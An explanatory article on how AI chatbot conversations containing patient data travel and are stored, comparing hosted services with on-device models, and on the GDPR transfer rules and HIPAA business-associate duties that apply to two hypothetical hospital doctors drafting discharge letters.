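# Privacy and data-transfer duties for AI chatbots on external servers, and what changes when the model runs on the device

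## How a chatbot handles a conversation, on a server and on a device

An AI chatbot answers messages with text from a large language model, a program that uses billions of numbers (its parameters, or weights) to predict the next fragment of text. Most people use a chatbot as a hosted service, where the model runs on servers that a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google controls. Each message travels to those servers over the internet. Smaller models can also run on an ordinary phone or laptop, which computes the reply without a server. Engineers call this on-device inference.

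Where the model runs matters legally because people tell chatbots a great deal about themselves and others. The most important laws for medical conversations in Europe and the United States are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). GDPR governs personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, in almost every sector. HIPAA is much narrower and applies only to parts of the health sector and the companies that handle patient information for them.

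### The roles, and two doctors

Both laws assign duties by role. Under GDPR, the controller decides why and how personal data are processed, and a processor processes them on the controller's behalf under a contract. A hospital that hires a payroll firm is the controller of its staff's salary data, and the payroll firm is its processor. A transfer happens when personal data are sent to, or merely made accessible to, a separate controller or processor outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

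HIPAA's covered entities are health plans, health care providers that bill electronically, and clearinghouses, which convert billing data between formats. A company that creates, receives, maintains or transmits patient information on a covered entity's behalf is its business associate, and HIPAA requires the two to have a contract called a business associate agreement (BAA). Protected health information (PHI) is identifiable health information that either of them holds, so a diagnosis in a patient's own diary is not PHI. Under GDPR, by contrast, whether information is personal data does not depend on who holds it.

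Two hypothetical hospital doctors, one in Munich and one in Ohio, each ask an assistant to draft a discharge letter, the summary for the family doctor of a patient who is going home. The Ohio hospital bills insurers electronically. Each doctor's first message contains the patient's name, date of birth, diagnosis and medicines, and the doctor then sends nine more messages to correct the draft. Each doctor could use either a hosted service that an American company runs on servers in the United States or a small model on a hospital laptop. The patients type nothing and may not know that the chat exists.

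### One message through a hosted service

If the Munich doctor uses the hosted service, the app or web page encrypts the first message and sends it to the provider's interface, which passes it to a model server. The reply comes back the same way. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) Support Pool of Experts, describes this general pattern and adds that the provider may log the query and the reply to find errors, and may reuse them as training data. Outside contractors wrote the report for the EDPB, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Their views are not necessarily the Board's, according to the Support Pool of Experts page on the EDPB website.

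This encryption protects the message only while it travels. A machine at the far end has to decrypt it, and that machine may not belong to the provider. OpenAI, for example, uses Cloudflare, a company that relays web traffic, to decrypt requests to its US and European addresses within the region the customer selected. The model server then works on readable text. It splits the doctor's notes into tokens (word fragments, each about three-quarters of an English word), processes them using the model's weights and produces the letter one token at a time.

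Classifiers, which are programs trained to spot prohibited content, also screen the conversation. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs may hold prompts, replies and the classifiers' output. OpenAI also scans images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspect images for human review, even where the customer has an agreement that excludes its content from the logs. Some misuse shows only across several requests, so a system that deletes each request immediately will miss it. Anthropic gave that reason for its plan to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

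Besides the logs, OpenAI stores what it calls application state, which is whatever a feature needs to work later. Saved conversations are the most obvious example, and the prompt cache is a less visible one. While processing a text, the model computes intermediate numbers for every token. The server may keep these numbers, encrypted, for up to a day to avoid recomputing them if the same text is sent again. If the text is a discharge letter, the stored numbers are derived from it, even though nobody would recognise the letter in them.

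Memory features create another store of user data. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the sources ChatGPT can draw on, depending on the user's plan and region: past chats, saved memories, standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from the chats they came from. Since April 2025 it has also compiled memories from chat history in the background, a process OpenAI calls "dreaming". With memory on, a detail from one patient's letter could therefore be included in the text the model reads for an unrelated request weeks later.

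Providers normally keep backup copies of databases like these so they can restore the service after a failure. If a user deletes a chat on Wednesday, Tuesday's backup still contains it until the provider overwrites that backup.

Few providers run all of this alone. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* of July 9, 2026 names 19 outside companies that handle data for its business products and its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. Six supply cloud computing. Snowflake provides data warehousing in the United States, and TaskUs, in the Philippines, handles customer support and content moderation. Support firms receive only what a customer chooses to share in a support case, and moderators receive samples of content that OpenAI's models have flagged. OpenAI does not use Snowflake or two of the other companies for API customers with zero data retention, a provider's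 commitment not to store prompts and replies after answering a request, subject to stated exceptions.

### Why the earlier messages go along each time

Processing a message does not change the model's weights, and the model keeps nothing of the exchange. For a later reply to take account of an earlier message, software has to give the model that message again. It does this by supplying the conversation history, which consists of the earlier messages and replies, attached files and any stored memories.

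OpenAI describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* states that the developer's software ordinarily sends the full conversation history with each request.

The volume adds up quickly. Say the doctor types 200 tokens per turn and the model returns 300. Turn one sends 200 tokens. Turn two sends those 200, the 300-token reply and 200 new ones, which makes 700. Every completed turn adds another 500, so turn *n* sends

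500(*n* − 1) + 200 tokens.

Turn ten sends 4,700 tokens. The ten turns together send 500 × (0 + 1 + … + 9) + 10 × 200 = 22,500 + 2,000 = 24,500 tokens, although the doctor typed only 2,000. More than half of the total, 13,500 tokens, consists of the model's earlier replies, which here are drafts of a letter about a patient. The patient's name, typed once in turn one, is sent ten times, not counting the drafts that repeat it. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so a twenty-turn chat sends 99,000 tokens for 4,000 typed.

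The provider can hold the history instead. OpenAI lets a developer send an identifier for the previous response or for the whole conversation, and its servers reload the earlier text. Anthropic has a similar feature in beta, message threads, which expire five minutes after the last request. Chatting through a web page works in much the same way, since the service keeps browser conversations in the cloud (Jeong, Lee and Park, 2025, *LangurTrace*). The network then carries each typed message once, but the model still has to take account of all 24,500 tokens, and OpenAI still bills the earlier ones as input. This reduces traffic but requires the provider to keep a record between turns.

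### The same message on a laptop

Suppose the Ohio doctor uses the small model on the hospital laptop. The chat app passes the message to a runtime, the software that loads the weights and does the computing, and the runtime returns the letter. Runtimes often behave like a server inside the machine. Jeong and colleagues found that the caller's address in the logs of one runtime, Ollama, was typically 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself.

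They also found that the chat app generally manages the conversation, rather than the model or the runtime. The app stores the history and sends it to the runtime again at each turn. The total is therefore still 24,500 tokens, but none of them leaves the laptop.

Memory is the main limit on running a model on a device. A conventional model needs all its weights in working memory, because the processor reads them for every token and flash storage is too slow for that. Developers shrink the model by rounding each weight to fewer bits, which somewhat reduces quality. A model with 4 billion weights takes up about 8 GB at 16 bits per weight, but about 2 GB at 4 bits.

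Practical estimates are somewhat higher. For Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 at 4 bits, University of Virginia's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements* gives 2.4 GB plus an amount that grows with the length of the text, from 0.4 GB at 4,000 tokens to 11.6 GB at 128,000. The discharge letter conversation reaches 5,000 tokens by the end of the tenth turn, so its history would take up about half a gigabyte. A very long patient file could need more memory than the model itself. For the newer Gemma 4 E4B, Google estimates 4.5 GB at 4 bits, or 2.2 to 2.5 GB in a special mobile format.

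Apple has partly worked around the limit. The 20 billion parameters of its largest on-device model stay in flash storage, and the device activates only 1 to 4 billion of them at a time. It chooses them once per prompt and occasionally reselects them, because swapping them for every token would take too long.

The laptop may well keep a copy of the letter, even though no outside server receives it. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) ran the same ten prompts through three popular tools on Windows and Linux, shut the machines down and searched their disks. LM Studio had saved all the prompts and replies in readable, timestamped files. Ollama had saved every prompt typed at its command line, but not the replies. With llama.cpp, the engine on which the other two are built, the result depended on how the user had started it. Prompts included in the launch command remained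 in the operating system's command history, while prompts typed in an interactive session were held only in working memory while the program ran and were not saved to disk. Ten prompts is a small test, but each method of use saved either all the prompts or none, so a longer script would probably have added little. The age of the software is a likelier source of error, because Murtuza installed these versions in August 2025 and later releases may store things differently.

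Other local apps store more than a list of chats. Jeong and colleagues found whole conversations in Jan's running log. GPT4All embeds uploaded files in the chat record, and Chatbox periodically backs up its chat file. A single laptop can therefore hold logs, stored history and backups, as a provider's servers do.

On Android phones, a system service called AICore can run Google's small Gemini Nano model on the device for other apps. According to Google's *Gemini Nano*, AICore has no direct internet access and keeps no record of the input or the result after processing them. The app that requested the text can still save it, and must do so if it shows earlier chats.

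### Four arrangements

Between the provider's data centre and the doctor's laptop there are two further possibilities, an organisation's own server and a hybrid assistant.

| Arrangement | Where the model computes the reply | Who controls that machine |
|---|---|---|
| On-device inference | The user's phone or computer | The user or their employer |
| Organisation's own server | A server that the hospital, say, runs for its staff | The organisation |
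| Hosted service | The provider's servers | The provider, often with cloud subcontractors |
| Hybrid assistant | The device for some requests, a server for others | Depends on the request |

A hospital that runs its own server keeps the text away from outside chatbot companies, but it takes on most of the steps those companies would otherwise handle. The letter still crosses a network, many staff share one machine, and the hospital decides what to log and back up. According to the EDPB Support Pool of Experts, an organisation that adopts a ready-made model can host it on its own infrastructure or in a third party's cloud. If the hospital rents a cloud, the letter again passes through an outside company's systems.

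An app's appearance doesn't reliably show whether the model runs on the device or on a server. Several of the programs that Jeong and colleagues tested run local models but also accept a key for a cloud model such as OpenAI's. With the key in place, the app keeps the chat list on the laptop but sends the accumulated history to the provider at every turn. A doctor could easily mistake this for on-device inference because the window looks the same.

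Hybrid assistants switch between models on the device and models on a server. Apple pairs its on-device models with larger ones on Private Cloud Compute, a server system that, according to Apple, never stores user data or shares it with anyone, including Apple. The most capable of these models runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Other developers' iPhone apps can also use the on-device model, Apple's servers or cloud models such as Claude and Gemini, and can switch between them within a continuous session, according to Apple's *What's new in iOS 27*. A server model that takes over in the middle of a chat has only the text the app sends it. If the discharge letter chat moves from the phone to a server at turn eight, and the new model is to continue with the full history, the app has to send the first seven turns as well. That is 3,700 tokens in a single request, including the patient's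 name.

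## GDPR rules on sending conversations outside Europe

Any use of the Munich patient's details must meet GDPR's ordinary rules, wherever the computer is. If the discharge letter goes to a server in the United States, the transfer must also meet the conditions in Chapter V of the regulation (Articles 44 to 50), which covers transfers to "third countries", meaning countries outside the European Economic Area (EEA). Chapter V is meant to keep people protected when their data leaves the EEA.

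GDPR does not define "transfer", and few court decisions interpret the word. In practice, organisations use the test in the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023). The guidelines do not bind courts, but the regulators that enforce GDPR wrote them together, so an organisation that ignores the test risks enforcement action.

### When a prompt is a transfer

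There is a transfer only if all three of these criteria hold:

1. A controller or processor (the exporter) is subject to GDPR for the processing in question.
2. The exporter sends the personal data to another controller or processor (the importer), or otherwise makes them available to it.
3. The importer is in a third country, whether or not GDPR also applies to it directly.

Suppose staff at a Munich clinic paste patient notes into a hosted chatbot that an American company runs from the United States. The clinic is in the EU and decides what happens to the notes, and it discloses them to a separate company in a third country. Each prompt with a patient's details is therefore a transfer, even if the company deletes it seconds later, because the criteria concern disclosure, not storage. If the app sends the whole conversation history at every turn, it transfers the same details again each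 time.

If the patient goes home and types the same diagnosis into the same chatbot, that is not a transfer. The EDPB gives the example of Maria, who lives in Italy and orders a dress from an online shop outside the EU. Maria is neither a controller nor a processor of her own data, so there is no exporter, and Chapter V does not apply to her order. The shop still has obligations, because under Article 3(2) GDPR directly binds foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. A chatbot company that markets its service to Europeans is in the same position as the shop.

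Maria also books a room on the website of a New York hotel that does not target or monitor people in Europe. GDPR does not apply to that hotel. GDPR also would not protect a European who told a chatbot meant only for Americans about a diagnosis.

Chapter V can still apply when the company that collected the data passes it on. If the dress shop gives Maria's address to a processor outside the EEA, that is a transfer, even if the processor is in the shop's own country. By the same reasoning, a US chatbot company bound by Article 3(2) makes a transfer when it passes a prompt from a user in Rome to a separate US cloud company, even though the prompt was already in the United States.

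The same diagnosis can therefore reach the same server with Chapter V's safeguards if the clinic sends it, but without them if the patient does. The EDPB accepts that data can face similar risks abroad, such as excessive government access, even when Chapter V does not count it as transferred. It expects controllers to deal with those risks under GDPR's general rules on security and accountability. That probably protects the patient less well, since nobody has to meet Chapter V's conditions before the chat begins.

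People also type information about others into chatbots. Someone who asks about their mother's symptoms is normally outside GDPR, which exempts purely personal or household activity. A self-employed psychotherapist who asks about a client is a controller, and makes a transfer if the service is abroad. If a clinic puts a foreign provider's chatbot on its own website, the clinic is probably the exporter, even though the patient types the data. The guidelines give no such example, but they treat data disclosed through cookies as sent by the website's operator, not the visitor, and a chatbot that works on the clinic's behalf looks similar.

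In another of the EDPB's examples, George works for a Polish company and opens its databases on his laptop while travelling outside the EEA. This is not a transfer, because employees are part of the controller rather than separate parties. The Munich doctor could likewise run a small model on a hospital laptop at a conference in Chicago without making a transfer, although the hospital would have to consider the risks and might forbid staff to take laptops to some countries. If the doctor pasted the letter into an American chatbot on the same trip, the hospital would be making a transfer.

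### Servers in Europe, staff abroad

A provider can store conversations in Frankfurt and still cause transfers outside Europe. Under the EDPB's test, giving someone abroad remote access makes the data available to them, even if a support engineer only sees the text on a screen. In one example, a company with no establishment in the EU provides support by viewing its European customers' data, which is stored in the EU. Each customer is making a transfer to that company. The Irish regulator's 2025 decision against TikTok concerned remote access by staff in China.

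If nobody outside Europe has access, there is no transfer, even if the provider's parent company is foreign. The EDPB describes a Danish company that hires the EU subsidiary of a foreign parent. The subsidiary processes the data only in the EU and gives its parent no access. It may still receive an order from a foreign authority under a law that applies beyond that country's borders. If it complies, the disclosure is a transfer, and if it does so against its customer's instructions, it also becomes a controller in its own right. The Danish company has to assess this possibility before signing the contract, because Article 28 allows it to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees.

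European customers may also contract with a provider's Irish company. Most of the big US and Chinese AI companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, according to *AI* (2026), a statement by the privacy campaign group noyb. A prompt sent to the Irish company is still within the EEA. When the Irish company passes it to its US parent, that is a transfer, because companies in one group can be separate controllers or processors. The EDPB applies this reasoning to an Irish subsidiary that puts its staff records in its parent's database. If the Irish company is a hospital's processor, the hospital shares responsibility for the transfer and could be liable for it.

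The EDPB's *Recommendations 01/2020 on measures that supplement transfer tools* (2021) tell customers that export data to map every destination, including any processors their own processor uses, such as OpenAI's contractor in the Philippines. An exporter that uses an international cloud has to find out whether data leave the EEA, unless the cloud company is established in the EEA and its contract clearly rules out any processing in third countries.

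### Adequacy, contract clauses and exceptions

An exporter should look first at Article 45, which lets the European Commission decide that a country, or part of one, protects personal data adequately. Data can then be sent there without further safeguards under Chapter V, and the exporter only has to monitor whether the decision remains in force. The current decision for the United States, the Data Privacy Framework (DPF) of 2023, covers only US companies that have certified that they follow its rules. Monitoring matters here because the Court of Justice struck down both of the DPF's predecessors, in 2015 and 2020.

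Without an adequacy decision, the exporter needs one of the safeguards in Article 46. Large corporate groups can ask regulators to approve binding corporate rules for transfers between their own companies, and GDPR also allows codes of conduct and certification. Most chatbot customers will look to standard contractual clauses (SCCs), which the Commission wrote. The 2021 set has four modules, and the right one depends on the roles of the two companies.

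| Module | Exporter and importer | Chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| One | Controller to controller | A provider's Irish company gives consumer chats to a US parent that uses them for its own purposes |
| Two | Controller to processor | A hospital contracts directly with a US provider that works on its instructions |
| Three | Processor to processor | A hospital contracts with the Irish company, which uses the US parent as a sub-processor |
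| Four | Processor to controller | A European hosting firm runs a chatbot for a US company and returns the conversations to it |

The Commission designed the 2021 set for importers whose processing is not subject to GDPR. This leaves a gap, because a US company that offers a chatbot to Europeans is often subject to GDPR under Article 3(2). In 2023 the EDPB noted that the Commission was developing an additional set for importers subject to GDPR. The gap matters most for consumer chats under module one. A US processor does not come under Article 3(2) just because it works for a European hospital.

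Exporters that sign the clauses must also check whether law and practice in the destination country would let the importer keep its promises, because a contract between two companies cannot bind a foreign intelligence agency. The Court of Justice set this requirement in its 2020 Schrems II ruling, and lawyers call the check a transfer impact assessment. Protection abroad must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though not identical.

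The EDPB expects the assessment to be specific. For a chatbot, the exporter would consider what the data are for, which companies handle them, whether the provider stores them abroad or only views them from there, whether the provider receives readable text, and where the data may go next. The exporter then examines whether public authorities' powers to obtain the data go beyond what is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society, and whether the people concerned have an effective remedy.

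If a problematic law might cover the transfer, the exporter can stop the transfer or add measures that make up for the protection the law removes. It can also go ahead without such measures if it can show in writing that it has no reason to believe authorities will apply the law to these data or this importer. That would be hard to show for a large chatbot company, because its records of private conversations are an obvious target for investigators.

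Article 49 contains narrow exceptions for transfers not covered by an adequacy decision or Article 46 safeguards. For example, a German hospital could send an unconscious American tourist's records to the patient's doctor in Ohio to protect the patient's life, but that exception would not cover sending its daily discharge letters to a chatbot. Another exception is explicit consent, but the exporter must explain the risks of the particular transfer, and public authorities cannot rely on consent when exercising public powers. The exceptions for contracts suit only occasional transfers. The EDPB says that exceptions must not become "the rule", so they are hard to justify for a tool that staff use every day.

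### Contract, legal basis and health data

A lawful transfer route satisfies only the rules on sending data outside Europe. If a provider acts as the hospital's processor, Article 28 also requires a contract, wherever the servers are. The contract must require the provider to follow documented instructions, keep the data confidential and secure, and obtain authorisation before using sub-processors. The provider must also help the hospital answer patients' requests, allow audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends. Modules two and three of the SCCs already include these terms. An exporter that relies on an adequacy decision does not sign the SCCs, so it needs a separate processor contract.

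A doctor who uses a personal consumer account bypasses all of this. The hospital then has no contract with the provider. The provider may also decide for itself to use the chat for training, which would make it a controller for that purpose.

The hospital also needs a legal basis under Article 6. For a discharge letter, this could be the treatment contract with the patient or, in a public hospital, a task in the public interest. Because the letter concerns health, Article 9 prohibits the processing unless one of its conditions applies. The most likely condition is Article 9(2)(h), which covers processing necessary for health care under the responsibility of someone bound by professional secrecy. A provider that collects health details directly from European consumers needs its own legal basis and Article 9 condition, and that condition will often have to be explicit consent.

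The requirement that processing be "necessary" is open to interpretation. Hospitals must write discharge letters, and GDPR does not require them to write these by hand. But if a model on the hospital's laptop writes an equally good letter, it is harder to justify sending the diagnosis to an outside provider. The hospital could argue that the provider's larger model makes fewer mistakes, which is a good argument if it has compared the two. Using the letter to train the provider's next model is a different purpose, and the need to treat the patient would not justify it.

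### Why encryption helps little

Encryption can protect stored files as well as messages in transit. The EDPB accepts that a European organisation can keep backups with a hosting company in a third country if the organisation encrypts them strongly first and the keys stay with it or with someone it trusts in the EEA or an equivalent jurisdiction. Neither the hosting company nor any authority that took the files could then read them.

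A chatbot provider is in a different position because its model normally needs readable text. The EDPB covers this situation in Use Case 6, in which a controller sends data to a cloud company, the company needs them "in the clear" to do its job, and the authorities in the company's country have excessive powers that apply in practice. The EDPB could not envisage any effective technical measure for this case. Encrypting the data in transit and on disk does not help if the company holds the keys. In the United States, companies covered by section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act must hand over imported data in their possession, custody or control, and this duty may extend to the keys.

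The EDPB does describe methods that would hide the text from the company. An exporter can split data between processors in different countries so that none of them can interpret its part, and the processors can then compute a joint result without revealing their parts to each other. The exporter has to show that the authorities could not put the pieces together, which is a demanding condition, and ordinary hosted chatbots do not work this way. In 2021 the EDPB left open the possibility that later technology might remove the need for readable access. Sealed cloud designs such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute are attempts at something close to that.

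Extra contract terms can help an exporter notice a problem. The importer can promise to report government requests, certify that it has built no back doors and accept audits. None of these promises prevents the importer from obeying a lawful order in its own country.

Later US safeguards changed the legal side of the finding for American providers. In October 2022 President Biden signed Executive Order 14086, which limits US signals intelligence to what is necessary and proportionate and lets Europeans bring complaints before a new Data Protection Review Court. The Commission relied on these safeguards when it adopted the DPF. In an information note of July 2023, the EDPB said that the safeguards protect data sent to the United States under any transfer tool, so exporters that use SCCs should take the Commission's assessment into account.

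Use Case 6 covers transfers to countries whose authorities have excessive powers. While the Commission's assessment stands, an exporter can argue that the United States is no longer such a country. The technical finding still holds, because an ordinary hosted model processes the text in readable form. That finding would matter again for US transfers if the US safeguards lapsed or the Court rejected the assessment, and it still applies to any other such country.

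### Whether removing names is enough

A hospital might replace the patient's name with a code before it sends the letter. Under GDPR, this is pseudonymisation if a separate, protected key can still link the code to the patient. GDPR still covers pseudonymised data, but not anonymous information. A person is identifiable if someone could identify them by any means reasonably likely to be used.

The EDPB accepts pseudonymisation as an effective extra safeguard for transfers only if strict conditions are met. The exporter must keep the key in the EEA or an equivalent jurisdiction and under its own control. Without the key, it must be impossible to attribute the data to a person or single that person out in a larger group. The exporter must also have established that foreign authorities could not identify the person by combining the data with other information they are likely to have.

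Medical free text often fails that test. If a letter describes a 58-year-old with a rare blood disease who broke a hip while paragliding on a stated date, anyone who saw a local news report of the accident may be able to identify the patient. The hospital's account also narrows the search to its own patients, and later messages can add more details. Replacing a name with a code protects the patient's identity better in a table of laboratory values than in a letter that has to tell a family doctor what happened.

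In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on September 4, 2025, the Court of Justice considered whether coded data are personal data for a recipient without the key. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It replaced the names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU bodies, found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

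The Court ruled that coded data may be anonymous, and therefore not personal data, for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying the people behind them. But the Court assessed the SRB's duty to inform people from the SRB's position when it collected the comments, and the SRB knew who had written them. The SRB therefore had to name Deloitte as a recipient, even if Deloitte could not identify the commenters. The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as GDPR does.

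The coded letter therefore remains personal data for a hospital that keeps the key. The hospital still needs a legal basis and an Article 9 condition, and it must tell patients who receives their information. The provider might be able to treat a thoroughly coded letter as anonymous if it cannot identify the patient.

It is less clear whether Chapter V then applies, because the Court was not dealing with a transfer to a third country. One could argue that it does not apply because the importer receives no personal data, or that it does because Chapter V binds the exporter, for whom the data are still personal. The second reading is closer to how the Court treated the duty to inform, and a hospital that wants to avoid a dispute should follow it.

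The Court also held that a personal opinion is information about the person who holds it. A doctor's instructions in a chat contain many opinions, for example that the draft understates the risk of another fall, and the doctor's work account links those opinions to the doctor. Even if the hospital removed all information about the patient, the prompts would probably still contain the doctor's personal data.

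### A stalled change to the definition

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for a company that could not itself identify the person, even if somebody else could. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary by writers who had urged the change, calls this the "entity-relative" approach. Supporters could say the proposal merely wrote the Court's reasoning into the law.

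In a joint opinion, the EDPB and the EDPS objected to the definition, writing that it "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as quoted in IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. They also objected to letting the Commission decide by implementing act when pseudonymised data stop being personal, since that would determine how far data protection law reaches.

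The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, deleted the new definition from its drafts early in 2026 and agreed its negotiating position in October. The position keeps the current definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. An earlier Council draft would have moved the test of reasonably likely means into the binding articles and instructed the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people. Practical criteria of that kind could be more useful to hospitals than a new definition.

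According to noyb, the Council's text would also make processing personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, by presuming that the company has an overriding legitimate interest. noyb opposes the text and reads it broadly, while White reports "clarifications" of the legal basis and a need for safeguards. Even on noyb's reading, a hospital would still have to comply with Chapter V when sending data outside Europe, because a legal basis for processing does not by itself permit a transfer.

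None of this is law yet. Parliament and the Council decide as equals, and they cannot start negotiating until Parliament has its own position. Parliament's work on that position has paused because its largest group, the European People's Party, is split, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a page dated December 7, 2026 from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. For now, GDPR's existing definition and the Court's interpretation of it apply.

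### The Munich letter, step by step

Suppose the Munich hospital wants to let its doctors use the hosted service and would contract directly with the US company.

1. The hospital is the controller and the doctor acts as its employee. It should therefore provide a business account under an Article 28 contract and forbid staff to use personal accounts for patient data.

2. It records its legal basis and its Article 9 condition. It also has to bind the provider to secrecy, because section 203 of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime for doctors to disclose patients' secrets without authority and requires them to bind outside helpers.

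3. It asks where the provider processes and stores the text and who can view it. Choosing storage in Frankfurt would not avoid a transfer if the US company's staff could open the conversation from home.

4. It applies the three criteria. The hospital is subject to GDPR, a separate company receives the letter, and that company is in the United States, so there is a transfer.

5. It checks the public DPF list for the exact company named in the contract. If that company has an active certification that covers the data, the adequacy decision supports the transfer and the hospital needs neither SCCs nor a transfer impact assessment.

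6. If the company is not on the list, GDPR would allow module two of the SCCs with an assessment. German law may still stop the plan. Section 393 of Book V of the Social Code, as enacted in 2024, lets health care providers process health data in a cloud outside Europe only where an adequacy decision exists and the company processing the data has an establishment in Germany.

7. It cuts the text down to what the task needs, since GDPR's rule of data minimisation also applies to transfers. Hospital software could replace the name and date of birth with placeholders and restore them in the finished letter. In the ten-turn chat, that would keep the name out of all ten requests and out of the drafts that travel with them. The hospital should still treat the text as personal data.

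8. It tells patients about the recipient, the transfer and the adequacy decision or safeguards behind it, and enters the transfer in its records. It will probably also need a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis that GDPR requires before high-risk processing.

9. It keeps checking the certification and the Commission's decision. If either one ends while a chat is open, the doctor cannot simply finish the letter. The next message may contain only a corrected comma, but the conversation history would go with it, and the hospital would be transferring the patient's diagnosis again without a lawful route.

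## HIPAA rules on giving patient information to a chatbot provider

HIPAA's rules depend mainly on whom the recipient of patient information works for, whereas GDPR's transfer rules depend on where the recipient is. If the Ohio hospital lets its doctors write discharge letters with a hosted service, the provider works for the hospital, so HIPAA binds the provider too, wherever its servers are.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes the HIPAA rules, and its Office for Civil Rights enforces them. The Privacy Rule limits how covered entities and business associates use and disclose PHI. The Security Rule requires them to protect electronic PHI, and the Breach Notification Rule requires them to report certain breaches.

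The Privacy Rule lets the hospital use and disclose PHI for treatment, payment and its own operations without the patient's signed authorization, and this includes using a chatbot for those purposes. The hospital must still make sure the provider is allowed to receive the PHI.

### When a provider becomes a business associate

*§ 160.103 Definitions*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), gives the legal definition of a business associate. It excludes the hospital's own workforce and requires that the company handle PHI for a regulated function, such as data analysis, billing or practice management. The listed functions don't include letter writing, but the list is open-ended, and HHS gives the example of an independent medical transcriptionist who works for a physician. A model that turns a doctor's notes into a letter does much the same job.

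A company that creates, receives, maintains or transmits protected health information (PHI) on behalf of a covered entity is a business associate, even if it does only one of these. A chatbot provider receives the prompt and creates the reply, and it usually maintains both for a while. A provider with zero data retention stores nothing afterwards, but it is still a business associate because it has received and created PHI.

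HIPAA makes an exception for conduits, such as the postal service, private couriers and their electronic equivalents. HHS's cloud computing guidance limits this exception to companies that only transmit PHI and store it no longer than delivery requires. An internet company that carries the doctor's encrypted message qualifies, but the chatbot provider does not, because it processes the content. A relay company that decrypts every request is harder to classify. The definition of a business associate includes transmission companies that need routine access to PHI, so the provider would be wise to treat such a relay as a subcontractor.

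Subcontractors that handle PHI are business associates too. If the chatbot provider rents servers from a cloud company, the hospital still signs a BAA with the chatbot provider, which signs another with the cloud company. The hospital doesn't need a BAA with the family doctor who receives the finished letter, because HIPAA exempts disclosures to a health care provider for treatment.

A company becomes a business associate through what it does, even if nobody has signed an agreement. A hospital that uses a cloud service for PHI without a BAA violates HIPAA. Oregon Health & Science University settled with HHS in 2016 after storing the PHI of more than 3,000 people on a cloud server without a BAA.

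The provider may not know that a doctor has pasted patient notes into an ordinary account. In that case, HIPAA gives it a defence if it corrects the problem within 30 days of when it knew or should have known about it, unless its ignorance was due to wilful neglect. It can do this by complying with HIPAA, returning the PHI securely or, if the customer agrees, destroying it.

### Encrypted data without the key

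Some cloud companies store only encrypted files and never hold the key. HHS calls these "no-view services" and treats the companies as business associates because they receive and maintain PHI, even though they cannot read it.

HHS's reason is that the Security Rule requires PHI to stay intact and available as well as secret. Malware can corrupt an encrypted file, and a flood can destroy the only copy. An intruder who takes over the cloud company's administrative tools could lock hospital staff out of their records without decrypting anything.

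Encryption reduces the company's duties. If only the hospital decides who can read the files, the two can agree that the hospital will check users' identities, and the company does not have to check them again. If thieves take files encrypted to HHS's standard but do not get the key, the company does not have to report a breach.

An ordinary chatbot's model needs readable text, so the chatbot is not a no-view service. The guidance matters more for sealed designs like Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which are meant to stop the operator from seeing the text while a server processes it. On HHS's reasoning, a company running such a system for a hospital would still need a BAA. The Court of Justice took a different approach to defining personal data in *EDPS v SRB*, where the data's status for a recipient depended on whether that recipient could identify anyone from it.

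### What the agreement must contain

Section 164.504(e) of the Privacy Rule lists the terms of a BAA.

| Required term | What it means for a chatbot |
|---|---|
| The permitted uses of PHI | The provider may draft letters if the agreement covers that, and may do nothing else with the text unless the agreement or the law allows it |
| Safeguards | The provider applies the Security Rule to prompts, replies, logs and caches that contain PHI |
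| Reporting | The provider tells the hospital about security incidents, breaches and uses outside the agreement |
| Subcontractors | Cloud hosts and moderators that handle PHI accept the same restrictions |
| Patients' rights | The provider makes PHI available so that the hospital can give patients access, correct errors and account for certain disclosures |
| Inspection | HHS can examine the provider's practices, books and records |
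| End of the contract | The provider returns or destroys all PHI if feasible, and otherwise keeps protecting it |
| Termination | The hospital can end the contract if the provider violates a material term |

The agreement generally cannot allow the provider to do what the hospital itself may not do. HHS adds that a covered entity may give a business associate PHI only for help with the covered entity's own health care functions, not for the associate's independent purposes, except for the associate's "proper management and administration". A provider would have a weak argument that this exception covers training its next model on the letters if the model will also serve every other customer. *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026), a guide from the law firm Morgan Lewis, advises against using PHI to train general-purpose models. It would limit other training to closed systems built by or for the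 covered entity, after checking what HIPAA permits.

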